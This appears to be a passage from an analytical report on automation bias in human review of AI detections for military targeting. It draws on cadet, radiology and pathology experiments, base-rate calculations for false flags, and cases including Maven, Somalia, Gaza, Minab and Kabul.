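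Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often civilians changed theirs. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, chance determined whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing that they had no way to check, which is sensible only if such claims are usually true. An analyst who receives an accredited detector is in much the same position.

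The experiment has other limits. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and the survey took them about 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how reviewers perform in the fourth hour of a shift. The two groups took part three years apart, and public AI changed rapidly in that time. The experiment did not test misses, because every participant was shown an aircraft. The advice was also right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate. Reviewers who have worked for months with a good detector may therefore be more likely than the cadets to follow its rare errors.

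### Knowledge, attitude and effort

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with some background know enough to trust the technology but not enough to see its limits.

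If so, a single short course on AI could leave reviewers more trusting than no course at all, though the finding doesn't quite establish that. A changed answer could be a correction as well as a mistake, and the study didn't assign people to different levels of knowledge. The fall at the highest scores also rests on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to 1.

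Reviewers' attitudes and the effort needed to make a correction also affect how well they catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI less when correction takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. Online workers looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

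Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half could simply reject it. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68 per cent, against 66 per cent in the other group). The extra work made people more inclined to accept any suggestion. The harm this does depends on the mix of flags, and it would do a great deal in the desert example, where 200 of 218 flags are false. An interface that takes one click to accept a flag and a typed explanation to reject it creates the same imbalance in effort. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

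Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Some participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and others saw three correct ones, but this did not change how they treated the rest.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. On average they spent as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so a log of viewing times can be used to find checks that reviewers skipped, but not checks they got wrong.

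Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the AI helped or hurt overall. The task also used tables rather than images, but the pattern is plausible for imagery. A reviewer will easily reject a "launcher" that is plainly a shadow. A pipe truck labeled as a launcher is more like the third kind of error, because rejecting it takes knowledge of what launchers look like.

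### Doctors with a wrong answer on the screen

Medical researchers have done more of this work, often with the specialists who would use the system. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) most closely addresses the problem of false flags. Nine radiologists in Munich searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial detection software and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm.

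The three least experienced readers rated these places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. They also recommended a further MRI scan 21 times with the mark, compared with 9 times without the software. The three most experienced readers rated the places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, both without the software and with the false mark.

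The same software helped the beginners find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69 per cent without it. Across all nine readers, the share rose from 88 to 97 per cent, and the average reading took about a quarter less time. But the software marked something on every scan, so these results don't cover scans where it marks nothing. Many of the radiologists said they trusted the software to find nearly everything and were not much concerned about what it might miss.

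Another experiment produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

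| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did badly. The figures can't be read directly as a rate of accepting false flags, because there are more ways to be slightly wrong when choosing among several graded categories than when answering yes or no. The opening run of correct suggestions is the part of the study most like military practice. Reviewers will develop the same trust in a detector that performs well in its first weeks, and the errors may come later, when the unit moves or the adversary repaints its vehicles.

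Other studies report smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent among students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of several medical studies, which found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The studies differ in how hard the task was, how reliable the AI seemed and what counted as a mistake, so their results vary widely and no single figure should be applied to a targeting cell.

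Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in their own experiment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. About 7 per cent of the time, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. If that figure is a share of all assessments, as the first West Point figures are, the rate among assessments where the advice was wrong must be higher.

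The experts made half of their estimates against a timer. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. The finding about larger mistakes is hard to apply to flags, since a reviewer either accepts a flagged launcher or doesn't. It may apply better to the position of a box, where a hurried reviewer could leave a larger error uncorrected. Earlier studies have found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure.

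A person can also resist the AI when naming what is in a picture but follow it when deciding what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on trainee doctors who saw breast images with wrong AI estimates of risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where the trainees named the right category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. If commanders behave similarly, a sound review of the label will not protect the later decision from the influence of a machine's ranking of targets.

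### Breast screening, where review works

Five radiology societies wrote in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies had cast doubt on the hope that a person and an AI would catch each other's errors. A very large trial has since shown that they can do so under good conditions.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 105,000 women had breast screening, either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one read the rest. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms barely increased.

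The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are the nearest thing to a count of misses. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference is too small to prove that AI reduced the number, but the results are good evidence that AI did not make misses noticeably more common.

Radiologists with AI support found cancer in about one woman in 150, so human review can work well even when most images contain nothing to find. Launchers in the desert example are about three times rarer. More importantly, a radiologist looked at every examination in full, including those the AI classified as safe, whereas reviewers in a typical detection programme see only flagged images.

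Most of the women whom the radiologists called back did not have cancer either. There were about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, and fewer than a third of the callbacks found cancer. That rate is acceptable because the women then have more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which usually show whether they have cancer before anyone operates. An agency could similarly treat a confirmed flag as a reason to point another sensor at the place. If it treats the flag as a finished identification, the Swedish results give little reason to trust it.

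### What carries over to military imagery

The direction of these effects is probably the same for imagery analysts. Specialists, students and online workers all accept some wrong suggestions that they would have rejected on their own, though experienced people do so less. There is no obvious reason why imagery analysts would be different.

The sizes of the effects do not carry over from radiology to military image analysis. A radiologist trains for years on bodies that differ little from one patient to the next, whereas an analyst may move from desert to forest images within a month. An adversary may also disguise what the analyst is looking for, which does not happen with tumours. A screening service can measure its reviewers because hospitals learn about many of their mistakes from biopsies and returning patients, but an agency often never learns whether a vehicle in an image was a launcher.

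Radiologists and military analysts face partly similar incentives. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel bound to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. An analyst could face similar blame for rejecting a flag on a launcher that later fires. A radiologist in doubt can order another scan. Kim and colleagues' readers could also express doubt, because they rated each place on a scale from certainly normal to certainly an aneurysm. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces doubtful reviewers to pick one, and fear of blame may push them towards accepting. A third option that sends the flag for more evidence would be a simple improvement.

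### Why people overlook rare objects

People miss a larger share of the objects they look for when those objects are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools. When one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed about 30 per cent, although the tools were no harder to see.

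People miss rare objects partly because they spend less time on each picture after seeing many empty ones. They also demand stronger evidence before answering "yes", which is reasonable when "yes" is nearly always wrong, but it leads them to dismiss faint or partly hidden objects. And after pressing "no" 200 times, they may press it again before they have finished looking.

A detector can reduce this problem. In the desert example, one tile in 500 contains a launcher, while about one in 12 of the detector's flags is a launcher. Launchers are therefore about forty times more common in what the reviewer sees, which should help the reviewer stay alert. This is one of the strongest arguments for letting software search first.

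Reviewers who check the images the detector left out face the same problem. The 9,782 unflagged desert tiles contain two launchers. The earlier sample-size calculations assumed that a reviewer who opens the right tile will see the launcher in it. With objects this rare, a reviewer could easily look straight at a launcher and miss it. If a reviewer finds no launchers in a sample, that is therefore even weaker evidence than the calculations suggest.

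Rarity also affects how people treat the flags. Eleven out of 12 desert flags are false, so a reviewer may get used to rejecting them and throw out real launchers too. At the depots, where 92 per cent of flags are right, the same reviewer may get used to accepting them and let false ones through. An agency should therefore measure its reviewers on a realistic mix of flags. Many experiments don't use one. For example, the West Point advice was wrong about half the time, and half of the Munich scans had a false mark.

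### From flags to a confirmed list

In the earlier desert example, the reviewer accepted about 95 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, which gave a list of 17 launchers and 20 other objects. The 10 per cent is invented, but it is not unduly pessimistic, because cadets abandoned about the same share of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

The reviewer has still improved the list considerably, from 8 per cent right to 46 per cent. A short formula shows how much any reviewer can do:

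launchers per false alarm after review = launchers per false alarm before review × (share of right flags accepted ÷ share of false flags accepted)

Before review, there are 18 launchers and 200 false alarms, or 0.09 launchers for each false alarm. This reviewer accepts 95 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the false alarms. The first rate is 9.5 times the second, so after review there are about 0.86 launchers for each false alarm. A list that is 90 per cent right would have nine launchers for each false alarm, and to produce it the reviewer would have to accept launchers at 100 times the rate of false alarms. A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of the launchers would therefore have to accept fewer than one false alarm in a hundred.

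| Share of false flags accepted | Launchers on the list | False alarms on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 2 | 90% |
| 5% | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 10% | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| 20% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

At the depots, the software correctly flags 1,800 launchers and raises 160 false alarms. The original reviewer would confirm 1,710 of the launchers and 16 of the false alarms, so the list would be 99 per cent right. An agency that tested its review at the depots could truthfully report an excellent result, then use the same people and software in the desert and get a list that is mostly wrong.

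The reviewer's overall accuracy also does not show how well they tell right flags from false ones. Somebody who rejected every flag in the desert would be correct about 92 per cent of the time but would find no launchers. An auditor should therefore ask for the acceptance rates for right and false flags, and for the number of each in the test.

### When the same features deceive both

The detector flags objects because they look like launchers, so its false flags are harder for a person to reject as well. The calculation so far does not account for this, because it treats all false flags as equally easy to reject.

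Suppose that 100 of the 9,980 empty desert tiles show pipe trucks. The reviewer mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher half the time, but makes that mistake with only 1 per cent of the other empty tiles. If the agency tests the reviewer on empty tiles chosen at random, it will measure an error rate of about 1.5 per cent. It would then expect the reviewer to confirm three of 200 false flags, and 85 per cent of the confirmed list to be right.

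But the detector does not flag tiles at random. Suppose it flags 80 of the pipe trucks and 120 of the other empty tiles, and the reviewer accepts 40 of the pipe trucks and about one of the others. The list then has 17 launchers and 41 false alarms, so it is 29 per cent right. The reviewer performed exactly as in the test, but the test was misleading because it contained mostly easy tiles, whereas the detector flagged a larger share of hard ones. Any measurement of reviewers should use tiles that the detector actually flagged.

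Agreement with the AI can also make a person more certain of a mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the pathology experiment, examined cases where the expert's first estimate was wrong and the AI's estimate was close to it. The experts followed the AI's advice more closely in these cases, and their confidence generally rose when the advice matched what they already thought. Time pressure increased their overall reliance on the AI but seemed to weaken this effect.

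Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues also cite a study of doctors judging the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. In another study they cite, people agreed more with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate one whose mistakes looked strange.

If two detectors have the same precision, one that mistakes bushes for launchers may be safer under human review than one that mistakes pipe trucks for launchers, because reviewers will reject the bushes. Precision figures don't show this difference, but an agency choosing between the detectors could measure it by having reviewers check each one's false flags and counting how many they accept.

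### Remedies that researchers have tested

Official documents mention training more often than any other remedy. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they were not randomly assigned to training. A small experiment offers more direct support. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those whose adviser had occasionally failed during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. This suggests letting analysts practise on the detector's real mistakes instead of only telling them that it makes some. Long experience also helps, but even the very experienced mammogram readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

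Reasonable evidence supports making people judge before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some versions of the interface made them think first, for example by requiring a decision before the advice appeared. Taken together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People least liked the versions that reduced it most, so an agency should expect reviewers to try to avoid judging images before seeing the software's answer.

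Reviewers can also become anchored to their first judgement. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* raises the possibility that anchoring led qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less than students did, to stick to their initial decisions. An unaided first look may therefore lead reviewers to accept fewer false flags but also to reject more correct ones. The West Point experiment can't show how large either effect is, because every participant answered before seeing the advice.

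Explanations, which try to show why the software reached its answer, have a poor record. One kind is a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found that they contradicted one another. In some, explanations made people more confident, and in others more doubtful. One study found that model cards reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. In the X-ray experiment, heatmaps tended to leave people unsure of their diagnosis. A heatmap on the pipe truck would probably highlight a long cylinder on wheels, which is what a reviewer would expect to see on a launcher.

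Telling reviewers how reliable the software is may do little on its own. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The cadets did respond to a general statement about testing, but it included no error rate and was no guide to whether the advice was right.

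Warnings attached to particular detections have worked better. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues put coloured borders around uncertain boxes, the average overlap between corrected and true boxes rose from 88.3 to 89.0 per cent, and people worked about 7 per cent faster. The gain is small and came mainly on the harder images. It is also a gain in placing the edges of a box, which matters for coordinates but does not help reviewers tell a truck from a launcher.

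## Human review in military operations

The West Point cadets had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. Reviewers in a real operation may get more or less time, depending on how many targets their commanders want and how many people share the work.

### Seconds per target

Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in May 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to use Maven to make a thousand high-quality decisions in one hour. MeriTalk quotes him describing these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if twenty reviewers shared the work.

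According to Probasco (2024), cited by Kahn and colleagues, the 18th Airborne Corps claims that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed comparably to the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues do not report how many of either group's targets were wrong, so the claim is mainly about speed and staffing.

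In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote the history of Project Maven, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. The table converts these rates, and the corps's busiest day for Ukraine, into time per target.

| Pace | Time per target, one reviewer on duty | Time per target, twenty on duty |
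|---|---|---|
| 267 a day | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

These averages assume that the reviewers do nothing else and that somebody is on duty around the clock. Manson's figure of 5,000 is what the software can process, and people may look closely at only some of those targets. Even so, the table shows why an auditor needs to know how many reviewers are on shift as well as how many targets there are. In 72 seconds a reviewer can search an image unaided and then check the flag, but in 3.6 seconds they can do little more than read the label. If two people review each target independently, the 72 seconds falls to 36.

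A system can process targets faster without reducing the time people spend studying each image. In a hypothetical example, suppose each target takes a person an hour, with 55 minutes spent fetching records and copying them between systems and five minutes spent studying the image. If software does all the fetching and copying, the same staff can handle twelve times as many targets and still study each image for five minutes. Any further increase would require more staff or less time per image.

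Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. Whether that speed is safe depends on the process, since a search for a file can safely take seconds but a judgement about what is in a picture often can't.

Manson also interviewed an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he could see little of why the software had flagged each target. Explanations have performed poorly in experiments, so that may matter less than whether he could see the original image and had time to study it. Quick acceptance would be reasonable for flags like those at the depots but dangerous for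 flags like those in the desert. His description fits both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing how many wrong flags he received and how many of those he rejected.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). At the Army's own goal of 1,000 an hour, the warning is clearly right for a unit with two or three reviewers. A unit with twenty would have time to check the label on most pictures, but it would rarely have time to obtain a different kind of evidence, which removed far more false alarms in the desert example than extra reviewers could have.

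### A raid, Barisha and Ukraine

During an early raid, a Maven algorithm marked a person in the bushes whom the screeners had overlooked, so they could look at that spot again. Kraus treats the episode as an early sign of the project's promise but does not report who the person was or what the raiding force did next. The detection was useful whoever the person was, because the force would want to know about either a hidden gunman or a frightened civilian.

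Maven reportedly had a similar success in October 2019, but the result was much worse. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm labourer called Barakat home from work at an olive press. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

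Shabibi's account of Maven's part in the raid comes from Manson's book, and the victims' story comes from interviews with the American broadcaster NPR. He strongly implies that the helicopters hit the vehicle Maven detected, which seems likely, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results, so the public does not know what the commander could see or how long he had to decide.

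If Shabibi's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road, and a reviewer checking the label would have been right to accept it. The fatal step was concluding that the people inside were a threat, and a box around a vehicle is no evidence of that. Without the detection, the three men might well have driven past unnoticed. An agency that measures success by the number of objects found would have counted this detection as a success.

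Kraus writes that the 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukraine slightly imprecise location data in packages called "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Ukrainian forces then had to decide whether to fire. Because the coordinates were imprecise, they presumably had to find many of the objects again with their own drones or other sources, which would have given a second organisation a chance to notice a mistake.

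The packages became easier to act on after the United States supplied HIMARS, a launcher whose rockets can steer to coordinates by GPS. The corps shared 70 targets on some days, and its record was 267. Kraus gives no figures for how many of them Ukraine struck or how many were misidentified. The episode is good evidence that the system produced targets Ukraine could use, but it does not establish the system's error rate.

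It also does not show that people can review 1,000 targets an hour. Even on the record day, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had well over an hour and a half for each package. They must also have looked at detections they rejected, but nobody has published how many.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The cases above are single events, but in November 2026 Shabibi and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from air strikes, published a comparison covering four years of American strikes in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version on Airwars' site, Shabibi, following Manson, dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years before and the two years after that date. The table's deaths per strike are calculated from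 those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than the earlier strikes did. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

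Policy changes unrelated to software are a good explanation for the additional strikes. Soon after taking office in 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that the military increased its use of private contractors.

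The timing of the increase in strikes fits the rules better than it fits Maven. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) counted 14 American strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018. Its totals differ from Airwars', but by its count strikes more than doubled in 2017, and Maven arrived only that December. The special operators there disconnected the early software, so Maven was probably in the country for part of the later period without influencing many strikes.

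Looser rules could also explain why a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars' data. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm they may accept. It covered four countries, but it too found only an association.

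The difference could also be due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily appear even if the underlying risk had not changed. Chance affects the death totals even more, because a single strike can kill many people. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) mentions an alleged drone strike at Illimey in early December 2017 that reportedly killed five civilians. Five deaths are a fifth of the total for the earlier period, so if Airwars counted them, it matters whether the strike came before or after the dividing date.

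The records also have gaps. Airwars combines news reports, military statements, the work of other investigators and Somali social media. An appendix to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) examines 329 likely American strikes from Airwars' data and reports that US Africa Command had claimed only 245 of them. The other 84 may include strikes by other forces or unacknowledged American strikes. If journalists paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, they would also have reported a larger share of the deaths.

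Africa Command's own figures are no better as a basis for comparison. In March 2019 it said its assessments had found no civilian casualties from any of its air strikes (The Washington Times, 2019). By February 2020 it had acknowledged two, a woman and a child it killed near El Buur in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Its internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it accepted none of them. Some of these reports may have been false, and the command has accused al-Shabaab of inventing casualties. But it acknowledged two casualties after reporting none, so its counts were not reliable.

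The Somali figures therefore weigh against any claim that Maven's arrival visibly reduced civilian deaths there, but they are only weak evidence that it increased them. Shabibi writes that it is almost impossible to assemble a large enough sample to settle the question, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The headline of his article in The Intercept gives the order of events accurately, but readers could easily read it as a claim about cause.

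### Gaza and lists of people

The best-known claim about rushed human review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to propose people as suspected fighters. The claim is not about image analysis. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers quoted by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man.

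Kahn and colleagues think the claim that human review took only seconds is probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by Dwoskin (2024) that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine every proposed target independently.

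These accounts disagree about how long reviewers took, and no outsider can resolve that without the military's logs. They disagree less than they seem to about responsibility. When commanders set a confidence threshold, they also decide how many wrong names they will accept. A rule that analysts must examine each name does not show how long they spent or what evidence they used.

Reviewers in Gaza checked a list of people rather than images, which also limits how much their experience shows about Maven. A reviewer can often tell from a good picture that a supposed launcher is a truck, but no picture shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. To check that, the reviewer would need the intelligence behind the name, such as intercepted calls or informants' reports. Checking only that the target is a man would leave nearly every wrong name on the list. The 20-second figure, if it is right,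 shows the danger of having reviewers make a check that cannot find the error, and should not be quoted as the time people spend on a flagged vehicle.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, Bloomberg's investigation *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

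The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database.

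It is less clear what the people who prepared the strike saw. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial picture from 2018, unless their images were poorer or they did not recognise what was in them.

None of these accounts shows that a detector labelled the school as a military building. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and somebody entered it into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets. The site was then among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that Admiral Brad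 Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack. Nothing in the reporting contradicts him, so a rule requiring a person to approve each target would not have prevented the strike.

Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts may be true. If Maven was never checking the age of the records, the lack of a warning did not mean they were current, but the staff seem to have taken it as reassurance, which is an error of omission. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already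 caught some anomalies.

The Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm, whose checks included mapping the civilians around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether one would have been enough. But a reviewer would have been looking for signs of a school, whereas staff who were only matching targets to the operation's aims had no particular reason to.

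An analyst had noticed the walls and the pitch without change-detection software, but the warning failed because it went into the wrong system. The software might also have marked them, and could plausibly have helped if someone had run it on recent images and sent the result to the people preparing the target. But its warning could have ended up in the wrong system too.

The official findings so far contain little about the software. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though its report is not binding. The Pentagon inquiry's findings are public only through anonymous officials. Lawmakers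 demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they will not be published until after 3 November. Anyone who cites Minab as a case of AI failure should first check whether the Pentagon has published the report and what it contains about Maven.

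### Kabul and the claim that detection saves lives

People also make fatal mistakes without this software. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The drone's operators had followed a car for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. He worked for an aid organisation, and the containers they had seen people load into the car most likely held water.

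Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed mistakes in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. A longer review does not guarantee a correct decision. The operators had eight hours, far more than 72 seconds, and used the time to collect details that fitted their theory.

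One member of the Maven team argued in a LinkedIn post that the ten Afghans would have lived if the project's work on drone video had not been delayed, which he blamed on Google's resistance. Kraus reports this as the most concrete version of the defenders' case. Part of the argument is plausible. Said found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, but that nobody would have noticed the child without looking for one. A detector that marks people scans every frame for them, so it might have put a box around the child, and someone might then have called off the strike in time.

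The detector would have been less help with the original mistake. It would correctly have marked a car, some men and perhaps some containers, but its labels would not have shown whether the containers held water or explosives, or whether the driver was an aid worker or a bomber. Repeated correct detections might even have strengthened the operators' theory, because each one would have confirmed that the car they were following was still there. According to Shabibi, a correct detection of this kind led directly to an attack at Barisha.

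Other defenders make broader claims. A senior Maven team member had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011. He told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The argument has some force for friendly fire, because software can check a position against a record of where friendly units are and does not get frightened. The general claim is false, at least for the detectors in the 18th Airborne Corps's tests, which identified fewer objects than the analysts did. The first models were much worse in unfamiliar terrain, where Manson puts their accuracy below 30 per cent. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures.

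A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people always say the technology will save lives without really specifying how. Kraus replies that software can spot civilians whom people miss. He is right, but only under certain conditions. The software has to be set up to detect people near the target as well as the target itself. Its output has to reach someone with the authority to stop the strike while there is still time. That person also has to treat an unexpected figure as a reason to wait, despite the pressure in a fast operation to treat it as another target.

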